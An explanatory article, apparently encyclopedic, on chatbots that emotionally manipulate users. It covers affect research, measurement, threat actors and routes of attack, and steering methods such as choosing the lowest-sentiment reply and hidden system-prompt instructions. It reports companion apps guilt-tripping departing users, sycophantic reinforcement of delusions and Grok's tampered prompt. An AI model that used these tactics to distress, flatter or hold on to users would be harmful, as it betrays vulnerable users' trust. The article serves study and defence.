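# Using chatbots to manipulate users emotionally

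## What is emotional manipulation by chatbot?

Emotional manipulation by chatbot is the use of a conversational computer program to covertly influence a person's feelings for a hidden purpose. The feelings may be pleasant, such as affection, or unpleasant, such as anxiety, sadness and anger. Someone who controls a chatbot might want to upset users simply to hurt them, or because they expect worried or angry users to be easier to push toward a decision.

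A manipulative reply can differ only slightly in wording from a neutral one. In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that a close friend has not answered a message since yesterday. A neutral chatbot would say that people often take a day or two, that the friend is probably busy, and that a short follow-up tomorrow would be fine. A chatbot trying to worry the user would say that a day is a long silence between close friends and ask whether the friend has seemed distant lately. The worrying reply contains no lie or insult, but a user who takes the question seriously will probably spend the evening searching recent weeks for signs of trouble.

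Both replies could come from the same language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A developer trains the model on a large body of writing and then tunes it to hold conversations. The operator, which deploys the chatbot to users, is often a different company. Operators give the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, that users normally never see. An operator could use them to ask for worrying replies, and the user with the silent friend would have no way of knowing. The potential harm is greater with a companion chatbot, one that its operator offers as a friend, partner or confidant (Replika is a well-known example), because people bring it this sort of trouble. An adversary is a person or organisation that uses a chatbot against the interests of the people talking to it, whether or not it is also the operator.

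### Why the particular feeling matters

*There is no happiness in positive affect* (LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams, 2024) explains that psychologists use *affect* for any state that feels good or bad. An emotion is directed at something and is usually short, while a mood lasts longer and need not be about anything. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* (Fisher-Fox, Prestigiacomo and Cyders, 2024) takes this distinction from the psychologist James Russell. For example, a user's fear of losing a chatbot friend is an emotion, but if it leaves them uneasy for the rest of the evening, that unease is a mood.

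Two scales describe most of these states. Valence runs from pleasure to displeasure, and arousal runs from calm or sluggish to keyed up. Anxiety, anger and sadness all have negative valence, but anxiety and anger are high in arousal, while sadness is low.

Anxiety and anger are similar in valence and arousal, but people in those two states behave very differently. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, reviewed 35 years of research and attributed the difference to how each emotion affects people's view of events. Angry people tend to see bad events as predictable, controllable and somebody else's fault, while frightened people tend to see them as unpredictable and outside anyone's control. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers gave each person in a nationally representative sample of Americans one of two real news stories, either a frightening one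 about anthrax or an infuriating one about people celebrating the attacks. The frightened readers saw more risk in the world, including risks unrelated to terrorism. The angry readers saw less risk and supported harsher policies against suspects.

In hypothetical choices between gambles and between jobs, sad participants tended to prefer high risk and high reward, while anxious participants tended to prefer the safe option. Sad people were also more impatient. Across several experiments, the typical sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less money than a neutral one to get it immediately instead of in three months. Making users sad would therefore backfire for an adversary who wanted them to be cautious, and neither sadness nor fear would help much in turning them against a third party.

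Lerner and colleagues also separate integral emotion, which arises from the decision at hand, from incidental emotion, which carries over from something unrelated, usually without the person noticing. In an early demonstration, people who had read depressing newspaper stories gave higher estimates of deaths from many causes, whether or not the causes resembled the stories. In a chatbot conversation, worry about a friend could similarly affect a later decision about something else. None of these experiments involved a chatbot, and Lerner and colleagues describe a young field with few definitive conclusions. Emotions also fade, and in at least one experiment, induced anger changed decisions made immediately but not those made after a ten-minute delay.

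### Persuasion, manipulation and plain cruelty

A chatbot can influence people without manipulating them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion mainly by what the user can see. Persuasion openly advocates a position that the recipient can judge on its merits, while manipulation pursues an undisclosed objective that the user never agreed to and has no reason to suspect. The paper adds two other features of manipulation, exploiting a person's weaknesses and tailoring the influence to an individual, but does not require every feature to be present.

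Philosophers have not settled on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out several competing accounts, and each has trouble with some familiar tactic. If manipulation is hidden influence, then guilt trips and nagging fall outside it, since the target can hardly miss them. If it is trickery, meaning that the manipulator induces a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the situation, then peer pressure is hard to include. If it is pressure short of coercion, then quiet misdirection drops out. (Statutes draw the line in yet other places.)

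The most useful test for manipulation by a chatbot is whether the aim is hidden, even if the influence is visible. A friend who sulks because you are leaving a party is pressuring you, but you know what the friend wants. When a companion chatbot sulks because you are leaving, the sulking may serve the operator's interest in longer sessions, and you see only loneliness. The test excludes some open guilt-tripping that people would ordinarily call manipulative, which is a real drawback.

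A chatbot may cause an unpleasant feeling as a goal in itself or as a means to something else, and researchers need different evidence for each. If the feeling is the goal, the harm is complete once the person feels it, and researchers can look for it by asking about mood. If the feeling is a means, the outcome that matters is what the person then believes, buys or does, and the feeling may be mild or gone by the time anyone asks. Most definitions are designed for the second case. For instance, Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, breaks manipulation into an intention to change a decision, an incentive to do so, and deniability, which doesn't easily cover upsetting someone for its own sake. A chatbot that openly insults its users is abusive but not manipulative, whereas a supposed confidant whose replies slowly leave a user feeling worthless is manipulative because the feeling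 doesn't fit the facts and the hidden aim is the hurt itself.

### Three kinds of case

Suppose the user with the silent friend did receive the worrying reply. There are at least three explanations for it.

Emotional steering is any method of making a chatbot's replies push toward a chosen feeling. In *deliberate hostile steering*, someone sets up the chatbot to make the user anxious or estrange them from a friend. Much of the evidence on hostile steering comes from experiments in which researchers play the adversary. Shen and colleagues, for example, gave some of their chatbots hidden harmful objectives and told participants the truth afterwards. In one of their illustrations, a user writes about feeling alone with no one to talk to. A chatbot with a hidden aim of increasing dependence might answer "I can be the one place you come to", while one with a benign aim would offer support without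 undermining the user's independence.

In *commercial design that exploits feelings*, the operator uses feelings such as worry to keep people chatting. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of intentional design of this kind: removing the natural stopping points in a conversation, adding cues of intimacy to speed up attachment, and building personas to encourage emotional dependence, which is reliance so strong that losing access causes distress. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users, includes emotional tactics that preserve engagement among the known problems of these products.

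In *unintended harm*, nobody wants the user to worry, but the model's reply takes on the anxious tone of the user's message. People also tend to take on the emotional tone of whoever they are interacting with, which is called emotional contagion. A chatbot that mirrors a gloomy user can reinforce the gloom. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, can have the same effect when the user's beliefs are bleak. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports on 1,674 dialogues between constructed personas and Replika in high-risk scenarios. Replika's emotional range was narrow, and its supportive or mirroring replies could reinforce harmful behaviour. Because the users were constructed, the dialogues show what Replika writes but not how it affects real people.

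Commercial design and unintended harm can be hard to tell apart. Ifländer and colleagues describe structural exploitation, in which a company optimises for engagement and exploitative patterns emerge that no employee planned. It seems reasonable to classify such cases by whose objective the effect serves. If it serves no one, the harm is unintended. If a company selects for longer sessions and worry lengthens sessions, the case is commercial, even if nobody at the company thought about worry. One philosophical account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this reading because it treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator does not care whether the method gives the target any good reason to feel or act as desired.

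The worrying reply reads the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the conversation, such as the system prompt, the training objective or the operator's records. The cases also support different conclusions. An experiment with a hostile system prompt can show that an effect is possible, but not whether anyone is causing it outside the laboratory. Studies of companion apps examine real products, but the companies behind them are trying to please or retain their users. An adversary trying to cause harm might do considerably more damage, or might drive people away.

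### Two hard examples

If a user describes crushing chest pain that spreads down one arm, a chatbot might reply that this may be a heart attack and that the user should call an ambulance now. The reply probably makes the user more afraid, but it isn't manipulative, because its aim is obvious, the user shares that aim, and the fear fits the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, which are not obviously manipulative even when the viewer learns nothing new from them.

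Now suppose the operator sells home heart monitors and has instructed the model to bring up accurate heart-attack statistics whenever a user mentions being tired. This is manipulation on the hidden-aim test because the sales motive is hidden, and on the trickery account because ordinary tiredness does not warrant that much fear. If the user really is at high risk, the fear is appropriate, so the sales pitch is manipulation only on the hidden-aim test. Accurate statements can still be manipulative, because the operator can choose which ones the model makes.

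The other example is a sad story. A user asks for a tale about an old dog's last day and cries at the end. The chatbot's text was meant to cause sadness and did, but the user had asked for it and nothing was hidden. On one view, which the encyclopedia finds reasonable, manipulation is not wrong at all in some contexts, such as when a drama plays on the emotions. Researchers who compared this story with a dull one would still find a rise in unpleasant feeling, perhaps as large as any an adversary could cause. Such a rise is therefore evidence that a chatbot can upset people, but upsetting them is manipulation only if there is also a hidden aim.

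The case of a depressed user who asks for such stories every night for two months is harder to classify. There is still no hidden aim, so any harm is unintended. Krook is concerned with patterns like this, where a chatbot reinforces a person's negative state over weeks, months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. He argues that knowing the chatbot is a machine may not protect the user.

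### Affective safety

Slow harm is central to *Affective AI Safety*, a 2026 proposal by Ifländer and colleagues. They define affective safety as covering the risks that would not exist, or would take a fundamentally different form, if humans were not emotional beings. A system is affectively unsafe if it infers, represents, optimises over or causally influences people's emotional states, and if this does harm even in normal use. Harm includes anything that sets back a person's wellbeing, undermines their emotional autonomy or impairs their ability to manage their own feelings, whether or not anyone intends it or the person recognises it as harmful. The category is therefore much wider than manipulation, and its focus on normal use makes deliberate adversaries a marginal case.

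The proposal sorts harms by timescale:

- *Single-turn harm* comes from one bad reply, for example a response to someone in crisis that makes the crisis worse. Existing content moderation and safety tests mostly aim at this.
- *Multi-turn harm* comes from accumulation. Each reply would pass inspection, but together they prime a mood, feed a harmful belief or build up over-dependence.
- *Long-term harm* is a change in the person: in what they expect from other people, and in whether their emotional reactions still reflect their own history and values. The proposal's name for the last of these is affective self-alienation.

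The worrying reply about the friend would probably be judged harmless on its own, but fifty replies like it might not be. The proposal also sorts harms by who bears them, including third parties. Here the third party would be the friend, who may lose a friendship without ever having used the chatbot.

Ifländer and colleagues insist that the timescales differ in kind, not just in length. But their summary table puts multi-turn and long-term harms in a single column, and they don't say how many messages or weeks separate one timescale from the next. Their argument is conceptual and draws on other people's data. Their most distinctive claim, that a person can be harmed in ways that feel authentic to them, is also the hardest to test, and they concede that asking people at the time is not enough to settle it.

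### How researchers measure the effect

Most experiments ask people how they feel at the time. A common instrument is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, or PANAS. Watson, Clark and Tellegen created it because many existing mood scales were unreliable or poorly validated (*Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*, 1988). It has twenty words, ten for positive affect and ten for negative affect, and respondents rate how much each word describes them from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely). The ten ratings on each scale add up to a score between 10 and 50. The instructions can refer to any period from the present moment to life in general, according to UBC Sauder's guide to the questionnaire, *Positive and Negative Affect Scale (PANAS)*. Experiments on a single conversation need the present-moment version.

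*Can Brief Listening to Mozart's Music Improve Visual Working Memory?* reproduces the negative words on the PANAS scale: distressed, upset, guilty, scared, hostile, irritable, ashamed, nervous, jittery and afraid. The list does not include "sad". LaRowe and colleagues explain that the scale uses "negative affect" in a narrow sense, to mean unpleasant feeling combined with high arousal, so distress is the typical case and sadness is not a core example. Many psychologists misread the term in its everyday sense, which covers any unpleasant feeling, including sadness. In a random sample of 140 articles from leading journals, more than half of those that relied on the underlying model showed signs of this misreading. A chatbot could therefore leave people quietly miserable while barely changing their PANAS score, so an unchanged score would be weak evidence that it had not saddened them.

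Automatic sentiment scores are cheaper, because a program computes them from text and nobody has to fill in a form. VADER, which C. J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert published in 2014, is a widely used one. It relies on a list of roughly 7,500 words and symbols that human raters scored from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive), with adjustments for negation, intensifiers such as "very", capital letters and exclamation marks. The program adds up the adjusted scores in a passage to a total *s* and converts it to a figure between −1 and +1:

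$$\text{compound score} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 15}}$$

A sentiment score describes a text's wording, not anyone's state of mind. The list counts "positive" as a pleasant word even in "The biopsy came back positive," and the worrying reply about the friend contains few words that would score as negative. Sentiment scores are a fair check on whether an instruction changed a chatbot's tone, but they are weak evidence of how readers felt.

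To find out whether a chatbot caused a change in feeling, researchers run a randomised trial, an experiment that assigns people to conditions by chance so that they can attribute differences in outcome to the condition. They often report the result as a standardised effect size, which allows comparison between studies that used different scales. The commonest is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group:

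$$d = \frac{M_{\text{treatment}} - M_{\text{control}}}{SD_{\text{pooled}}}$$

If people who talked to a worrying chatbot averaged 18 on the negative PANAS scale, people who talked to a neutral one averaged 15, and the standard deviation was 6, then *d* would be 0.5. By convention, that is a medium effect, while 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person from the worrying-chatbot group would score higher than one from the neutral group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot made no difference. Because *d* depends on the spread of scores as well as the difference between averages, the same three-point rise would count as a larger effect in a group of people with very similar moods. *d* also doesn't measure how long an effect lasts, so a jolt that fades in ten minutes can have the same value on the day of the test as a low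 mood that lasts a month.

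## Who might want to upset a chatbot's users, and how could they reach them?

In security research, a threat model describes who might attack a system, how they could get in, what they want and whom they would target. For a chatbot that upsets its users, the possible attackers include a hostile app operator, a state, a fraudster, an abusive acquaintance and an insider at the company that runs the chatbot. Nadine Flegel, Tilo Mentler, Kristof Van Laerhoven and a co-author (2022) asked what would happen if a chatbot tried to manipulate its user's emotions, and proposed a framework for exploring chatbots with hidden intentions.

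There appears to be no public case of a state or a criminal running a chatbot to cause distress for its own sake. The evidence comes from experiments, incidents in which someone tampered with a chatbot for another reason, studies of commercial apps, and the opinions of security analysts.

### Who would do it, and why

| Actor | Possible aim | Likely way in | Likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile app operator | Money, data or influence | Owning the app | Anyone who installs it |
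| State | Secrets, recruits or a demoralised public | An app it controls, or an altered model | Officials and people close to them, or a whole population |
| Fraudster | A hurried payment | Owning an app, or publishing a companion on someone else's | Lonely or worried people |
| Abusive acquaintance | Revenge or control | The victim's phone and the chatbot's stored memory | One person |
| Insider | A grudge or a political point | The system prompt | Every user at once |

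These pairings are educated guesses. The abusive acquaintance most plausibly wants distress for its own sake, and perhaps so does a state that wants to demoralise a population. The other actors would cause distress to achieve something else, and it is often an ineffective way to do so.

Zhan and Such (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested one such aim, extracting personal information, in a randomised trial with 502 participants. They wrote system prompts that made chatbots try to do this using several strategies. The malicious chatbots obtained significantly more information than benign ones, and the most effective strategies relied on the social side of privacy while keeping people's sense of risk low. A spy or thief who wants information would therefore probably do better to put users at ease than to frighten them.

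Once the user trusts the chatbot, a fraudster might turn to fear to get money quickly. Sadness could also help, since sad people in the experiments that Lerner and colleagues reviewed accepted less money in order to be paid sooner.

### Ways in

The owner of an app has the most control, because they choose the model, write the system prompt and keep the conversations. They can also change the product after people have started using it. Chip Usher, who spent 32 years in the CIA and now works on intelligence at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American nonprofit, described an example on SpyCast's *AI Companions May Be China's Next Recruitment Tool* (2026). His ten-year-old son had a device in his bedroom for playing music, and the manufacturer turned it into a conversational AI with an update, without telling customers. Usher's wife found out when she overheard the boy discussing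 school with the device, which he told her was his most sympathetic friend.

The manufacturer presumably wanted to improve its product, but a hostile owner could send out an update in the same way. Some owners already manipulate users' feelings for commercial reasons. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that researchers examined companion apps from six companies and found that five used manipulative replies when users said goodbye.

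The best-documented case of tampering with a system prompt concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's instructions. Grok then started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about baseball, video games or the new name of a streaming service. xAI said that an employee had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company admitted the change had bypassed its review process. In February xAI had blamed another employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

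There is no sign that either change was meant to upset anyone. But the May incident shows that one employee could alter a chatbot's replies to a very large number of people. Users noticed within hours because the replies were clearly out of place. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got one after posting a photo from a dog show and asking "is this true?" She concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer and, by mistake, made it appear much more often than intended. An instruction to sound a little more doubtful about users' friends would be harder to notice. After the incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Publishing the prompts would help outsiders catch a hostile change only if the published version is the one in use.

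An adversary could also alter the model itself. Many operators build their products on models that others trained and released for download, so an adversary who passed off an altered copy as the original could reach those operators' users without the operators knowing. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*, which summarises a study by the think tank RAND, describes two related hypothetical attacks. The adversary could create hundreds of fake websites, hoping that developers would collect them as training data, or could hack a chosen person's device and install tainted AI software.

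HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an article by the physician Matthew Turner, cites RAND's point that controlling 0.1% of a model's training data could be enough to make it produce false information or gibberish. Turner also reports that in April 2026, Swedish researchers announced that they had got an invented disease, "bixonimania", into the data of several language models, which then presented it as real. But planting a false fact is probably much easier than changing how a model treats people over a long conversation.

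Companion chatbots typically store information about a user and draw on it in later conversations. Someone close to the victim who could unlock the victim's phone might be able to plant a false memory, which could keep affecting the chatbot's replies long after the victim had the phone back. Memory can also cause unintended harm without any tampering. Turner writes that chatbots' growing ability to recall earlier conversations lets users build elaborate shared delusions with them.

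### How easily a hostile companion could go unnoticed

Scientific American's *Chatbot Honeypot*, an opinion article from 2023, found no indication that the most popular companion apps were exploitative. It warned that a malicious app could operate unnoticed among the many imitations by little-known developers.

There are now many AI companion apps. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, searched Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2025 for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend". They found 489 different apps that advertised a lasting character, free-form conversation and generative AI, excluding those built only for tasks. In December, one researcher tested 30 of them: the ten with the most reviews, ten picked at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from the remaining 90%. The researcher signed up, explored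 the menus, sent nine scripted messages, and tried to delete the conversations, the companion and the account.

In 16 of the 30 apps, users could create companions and share them with the public, so an adversary could reach other users without owning an app or breaking into one. Nine of the 16 had leaderboards for companions or their creators, so a popular companion could reach many people. Whoever publishes a companion controls its character but not the operator's instructions. The terms of service that Brigham and colleagues could find all banned at least some harmful uses.

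The apps also gather information that would help someone work out how to hurt a particular user. Twenty-three of the 30 asked new users for more than a name and age, and seven asked about sexual or romantic interests. One, Linky AI, gave in-app currency to people who supplied photos or their height, weight and occupation. Of the 27 privacy policies the researchers found, 19 said the company collected users' conversations with their companions. When a researcher sent the message "im depressed", none of the apps showed a warning or a link to help, although seven mentioned crisis services in their terms or documentation.

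These findings concern commercial design and show opportunities for harm rather than attacks. Brigham and colleagues considered two kinds of threat: apps that harm their users, and malicious users who harm people outside the app, for example by building a companion from someone's photos without consent. A user who publishes a hostile companion for other users fits neither description well. The researchers leave to future work the question of whether shared companions distress the people who try them. They did not try any harmful uses themselves, for legal and ethical reasons.

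### From first contact to action

Guillory, Borsky and Guingrich propose a framework for how an adversary might lead a person from installing a chatbot to doing something in the real world. They call it the ATHENA kill chain, after the military term for the steps an attack has to complete. For example, the target might be a recently divorced technician at a power company who downloads a free companion chatbot.

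- *Access.* The chatbot becomes part of the technician's daily routine and starts to collect information.
- *Trust.* It remembers birthdays, gives sound advice and shares made-up secrets of its own, so the technician comes to believe what it writes.
- *Hook.* The technician gets something worth coming back for, such as comfort or affection, and begins to depend on it.
- *Entice or Enrage.* The chatbot strengthens feelings that are already there. Irritation with the power company, for instance, grows into a serious grievance.
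- *Normalize.* The technician's idea of what is reasonable shifts, and friends who disagree count for less.
- *Actions.* The technician does something outside the conversation. In this case it might be leaking documents, but it could also be a purchase, a vote or a protest.

ATHENA is an untested conceptual proposal. Guillory and colleagues don't estimate how many people would move from one stage to the next or how long that would take, and they don't say whether the stages have to come in this order. They acknowledge that every stage can occur naturally in systems designed for engagement, and that the sequence resembles both a marketing funnel and psychological grooming. Any successful commercial companion app would pass through the first three stages, so reaching them is weak evidence that an app is hostile. The real incidents they list, such as a chatbot encouraging a man to assassinate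 Queen Elizabeth II, do not appear to involve a hostile operator.

An adversary who only wanted to cause distress could stop at the fourth stage. One of Guillory and colleagues' imagined scenarios suggests an even simpler method. Sam, who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for six months, is devastated when a notification announces that the company has discontinued it. An adversary who owned the app could distress all of its users at once in the same way, without the chatbot writing anything unkind. Brigham and colleagues cite survey research in which people described grief after losing a chatbot.

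### Could an adversary induce psychosis?

*Manipulating Minds*, a RAND study by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer (2025), examines whether an adversary could weaponise a more extreme harm, AI-induced psychosis. This is an informal name for delusions that begin or get worse during heavy chatbot use. The leading explanation is a loop in which a sycophantic chatbot endorses a vulnerable user's belief, the user returns with a stronger version, and the chatbot endorses that too.

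Kiplinger reports that the study found 49 documented cases, mostly among people who already had mental health conditions or delusions. The scale is hard to estimate because any count depends largely on the definition, according to the study. Very few people with no psychiatric history lost touch with reality, but the count would be much larger if it included everyone whose strange belief a chatbot had encouraged. Kiplinger also quotes OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of its users show signs of a possible mental health emergency in a given week. That is 70,000 people for every 100 million users, but it includes people who would have been ill anyway, so it doesn't measure the harm done by the chatbot.

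Treyger and colleagues looked at three kinds of scenario: chatbots that reinforce delusions by accident, adversaries who do it on purpose, and a future, more general AI whose goals are badly misaligned with people's. They expect accidental cases to remain limited in number and see no reason for them to be concentrated among people who matter to national security. The big AI companies would probably notice a deliberate campaign quickly, many people are not susceptible, and few of those who come to hold a false belief act on it violently. They more often stop taking medication or withdraw from other people. The study includes a scenario in which an adversary deludes one group into destroying another, as in the Rwandan genocide, but according to Turner's article, the researchers thought this unlikely and found a slight rise in violence across a large population more plausible.

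They worried more about targeted use because the damage then depends on who the victims are, not how many there are. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* also presents this as the greater concern. In Turner's example, an adversary would try to cut a single intelligence officer off from other people, fill the officer's social media feed with conspiracy theories and propaganda, and encourage ever heavier use of AI. Targeting one person would avoid some of the obstacles, since the adversary could pick someone who already seemed vulnerable, and the campaign would be harder to spot than one against millions. But it would require influence over much more than a chatbot, and only a well-funded adversary would go to so much trouble.

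Ordinary distress should be easier to cause than psychosis. Most people can become anxious or sad, even if few are prone to delusions, and an adversary who only wants someone to suffer does not need that person to act on a belief. The RAND study's reassuring conclusions therefore apply only partly to this milder harm, though large campaigns, at least, would still risk detection.

### Companions run from abroad

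Usher thinks China is the state most likely to use companion chatbots to manipulate users. He says that most of the popular ones are Chinese, and that one of them, Talkie, has about 11 million users in the United States. Chinese law requires companies to give the security services data on request, and Usher suspects that companies would also give them access to particular users' conversations.

He compares a companion chatbot to a case officer, an intelligence officer who recruits and looks after spies. Both get to know a person, learn the person's fears, and look for weaknesses. A case officer can meet only a few people a day, but a chatbot can talk to tens of thousands. A trusted companion could also slowly change a user's opinions, for example about who should control Taiwan.

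NewsUSA's *What AI Companions Mean for National Security* sets out SCSP's recommendations. The group wants to ban companions from countries that concern US intelligence, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to make app stores label where each one was developed. It also wants the United States to explore using companions for its own foreign intelligence gathering, so America's rivals may not be the only states with an interest in them. (Usher would rule out using them for romantic entrapment.)

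*China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, argues that the United States should assess AI companions as a security risk as well as a consumer product. China has already introduced domestic rules against emotional dependence, but its companies may offer products with different safeguards abroad. The brief proposes that the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating companion chatbots, share its findings with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The agencies would work together as they already do when reviewing foreign investment in telecommunications.

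Both groups make a good case that a foreign state could get access, but their evidence that any state has used a companion against its users is much weaker. The FDD brief names no such case, and the harm to users that it describes involves an American product, Character.AI. Usher says he has no specific evidence about North Korea, and his comments on China are about what worries him. The dangers they describe are also mostly espionage and propaganda, for which a state would want users to stay fond of the chatbot. A ban on foreign apps would not have prevented the Grok incident, which happened inside an American company.

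### Would it be worth the trouble?

People can close an app that upsets them, but some don't do so straight away. In research described by the Harvard Gazette, all six types of manipulative reply to a goodbye kept people chatting for longer than an ordinary reply did, even though some of the more aggressive ones made people angry or guilty, or struck them as creepy. These replies were a commercial tactic, and people who stay for a few more messages may not come back the next day. Someone who depends on a companion chatbot would presumably find it even harder to leave.

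Over weeks, though, an unpleasant chatbot would probably lose users to pleasanter ones, since there are hundreds to choose from. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to upset a whole population. An adversary could reduce it by keeping the chatbot friendly most of the time and making it discouraging on only one subject, such as the user's marriage. The user might then blame the marriage for feeling bad. But milder manipulation is likely to do less harm in each conversation, and nobody has shown that an adversary could keep a large audience while making it steadily more miserable. The problem matters much less to an adversary with a single target, who needs to keep only one user.

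Anyone who wants to frighten strangers can already spread alarming rumours on social media, and fraudsters can frighten people over the phone. Usher replies that a chatbot costs little for the number of people it reaches. Unlike a rumour, it can also adapt to each person's worries, and the conversation is private, so friends and journalists are unlikely to see it and object. Those advantages matter most to an adversary who needs a long relationship with the target, such as an intelligence service. Someone who just wants to hurt an ex-partner can send a cruel message for free, and would have a reason to tamper with the ex-partner's chatbot mainly if they needed to stay anonymous.

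## How can a chatbot be steered toward a particular emotion?

Researchers have published four main ways to steer a chatbot's emotional effect. They can generate several replies and send the one with the right tone, give the model hidden instructions, add a fixed vector to its internal activations, or train it with a reward that depends on how the user reacts. Most of this research is meant to make chatbots kinder or more expressive, but the methods can also target unpleasant emotions, and a few researchers have used them that way.

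### Sounding sad and making someone sad

A chatbot that expresses sadness does not necessarily make its user sad. If a companion chatbot says it had a miserable day, one user may become sad too, while another enjoys comforting it. A constantly cheerful chatbot can make a grieving person feel worse. Most studies of emotional steering measure the emotion in the chatbot's text, which is much easier than measuring users' feelings.

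The emotion a chatbot is designed to convey is only loosely connected to the emotion its user feels. In *The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions* (2024), 46 people talked to an on-screen character run by a language model and rated their own feelings. They found the conversation more pleasant when the character was extraverted than when it was introverted. The character's personality had no detectable effect on their arousal, but a knowledge test and a persuasion exercise were both more arousing than small talk. *Don't Get Too Excited* (Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with virtual humans that had a similar result. Participants felt the intended degree of pleasantness, but they recognised the intended arousal without feeling it.

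A gloomy tone might make a conversation unpleasant without producing high-arousal states such as anxiety or anger. An adversary who wanted to produce those states would probably have to focus more on what the chatbot talked about.

### Choosing among candidate replies

A language model can answer the same message in many ways because it picks each word partly at random. In the simplest steering method, a program has the model generate several replies, scores the tone of each, and sends the most extreme one. This method doesn't change the model.

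Poehler, Flegel and colleagues (2022), in *A chat with Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, used this method in a prototype built at the University of Siegen, the framework for hidden intentions that the previous section mentioned. Their website assigned each visitor at random to a benign or a malicious version of the same chatbot. For every reply, the system gave the last 20 messages to GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small, freely available language model, and sampled ten possible answers. It scored each one with VADER, the word-list program for measuring sentiment. The benign version sent the answer with the highest score and the malicious version sent the one with the lowest:

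$$r_{\text{sent}} = \underset{r \,\in\, \{r_1, \dots, r_{10}\}}{\arg\min}\ \text{VADER}(r)$$

The term *arg min* means "the item for which this quantity is smallest", so the formula picks out a reply, not a score. Suppose a user writes that a friend has not answered since yesterday, and four of the ten candidates are these, with invented scores:

| Candidate reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "I'm sure she'll answer soon. You're such great friends!" | +0.9 |
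| "People often take a day or two to reply." | 0.0 |
| "Has she seemed distant lately?" | 0.0 |
| "How horrible. I hate it when people ignore me." | −0.9 |

The malicious version would send the last reply, which has the most unpleasant words, unless one of the other six scored lower. The question about the friend seeming distant would probably worry the user more, but VADER scores it no lower than the reassurance above it. Selecting replies by sentiment therefore makes a chatbot sound negative, but may pass over the replies that would do the most harm.

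Poehler and colleagues examined 60 chats, 30 with each version. Both versions began in a neutral to positive range. The malicious one usually became much more negative as the conversation went on, while the benign one tended to become more positive. Some gap was inevitable, since the researchers used VADER both to choose the replies and to evaluate them. More interestingly, the gap grew. Each chosen reply became part of the text the model continued, so a gloomy reply made further gloomy candidates more likely. Users may have contributed by answering in kind, and their messages sometimes pushed the sentiment sharply up or down.

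The design relied on emotional contagion, but Poehler and colleagues never tested whether it occurred. They did not ask users how they felt or score the sentiment of what users wrote, and they called such an evaluation the most important next step. The prototype shows that a simple program can make a chatbot's language more negative over a conversation, but it provides no evidence that anyone felt worse. A researcher also had to approve every reply before the user saw it, and each reply took 10 to 15 seconds to compute.

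Selection is limited to the replies the model produces. If the scores of possible replies followed a bell curve, the lowest of ten would average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of a hundred only about 2.5. A modern chatbot that its developer has trained to be supportive might produce ten kind replies, so selecting the least kind would still yield a kind reply.

### Hidden instructions

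An operator can also describe the desired tone in the system prompt. This requires no technical skill and no access to the model's internals. Someone changed Grok's replies this way in 2025. A model may refuse an openly harmful instruction (a later section covers how often), but a request to sound unhappy is not obviously harmful.

Some models struggle to follow such an instruction for a whole conversation. Fazzi and colleagues instructed 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to play characters in particular moods. They combined five levels of pleasantness with five levels of arousal, and an automatic classifier estimated both from the replies. The models varied greatly, with a correlation between requested and measured pleasantness of 0.78 for Mistral but only 0.15 for Orca 2. Most were worse at matching the requested arousal. The models also tended to write text that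 was more pleasant and less excited than requested.

Fazzi and colleagues then took the four best models and had two copies of each talk to each other for 20 rounds. When the instructions called for a negative mood, the replies were often more than two points too positive on the rating scale. They also paired characters with opposite moods, such as one very happy and one very unhappy, both highly excited. With three of the four models, the difference in the characters' pleasantness shrank from about two points to less than half a point by the end. Usually the unhappy character cheered up. In one conversation, a character who was supposed to be miserable began by predicting disaster, but within a few turns was laughing and proposing that they both abandon caution. With the fourth model, Mistral, the difference shrank only from 1.9 points to 1.4.

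A hidden instruction to be negative may lose its effect as the conversation continues. That would hinder an adversary who wants to wear someone down slowly, but the evidence is limited. Fazzi and colleagues ran only ten conversations per model in each round of their experiment, they used fairly small models that newer ones have since overtaken, and the chatbots only talked to other chatbots. A person who started the conversation in low spirits might make the chatbot more negative instead.

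### Adding a vector to the model's activations

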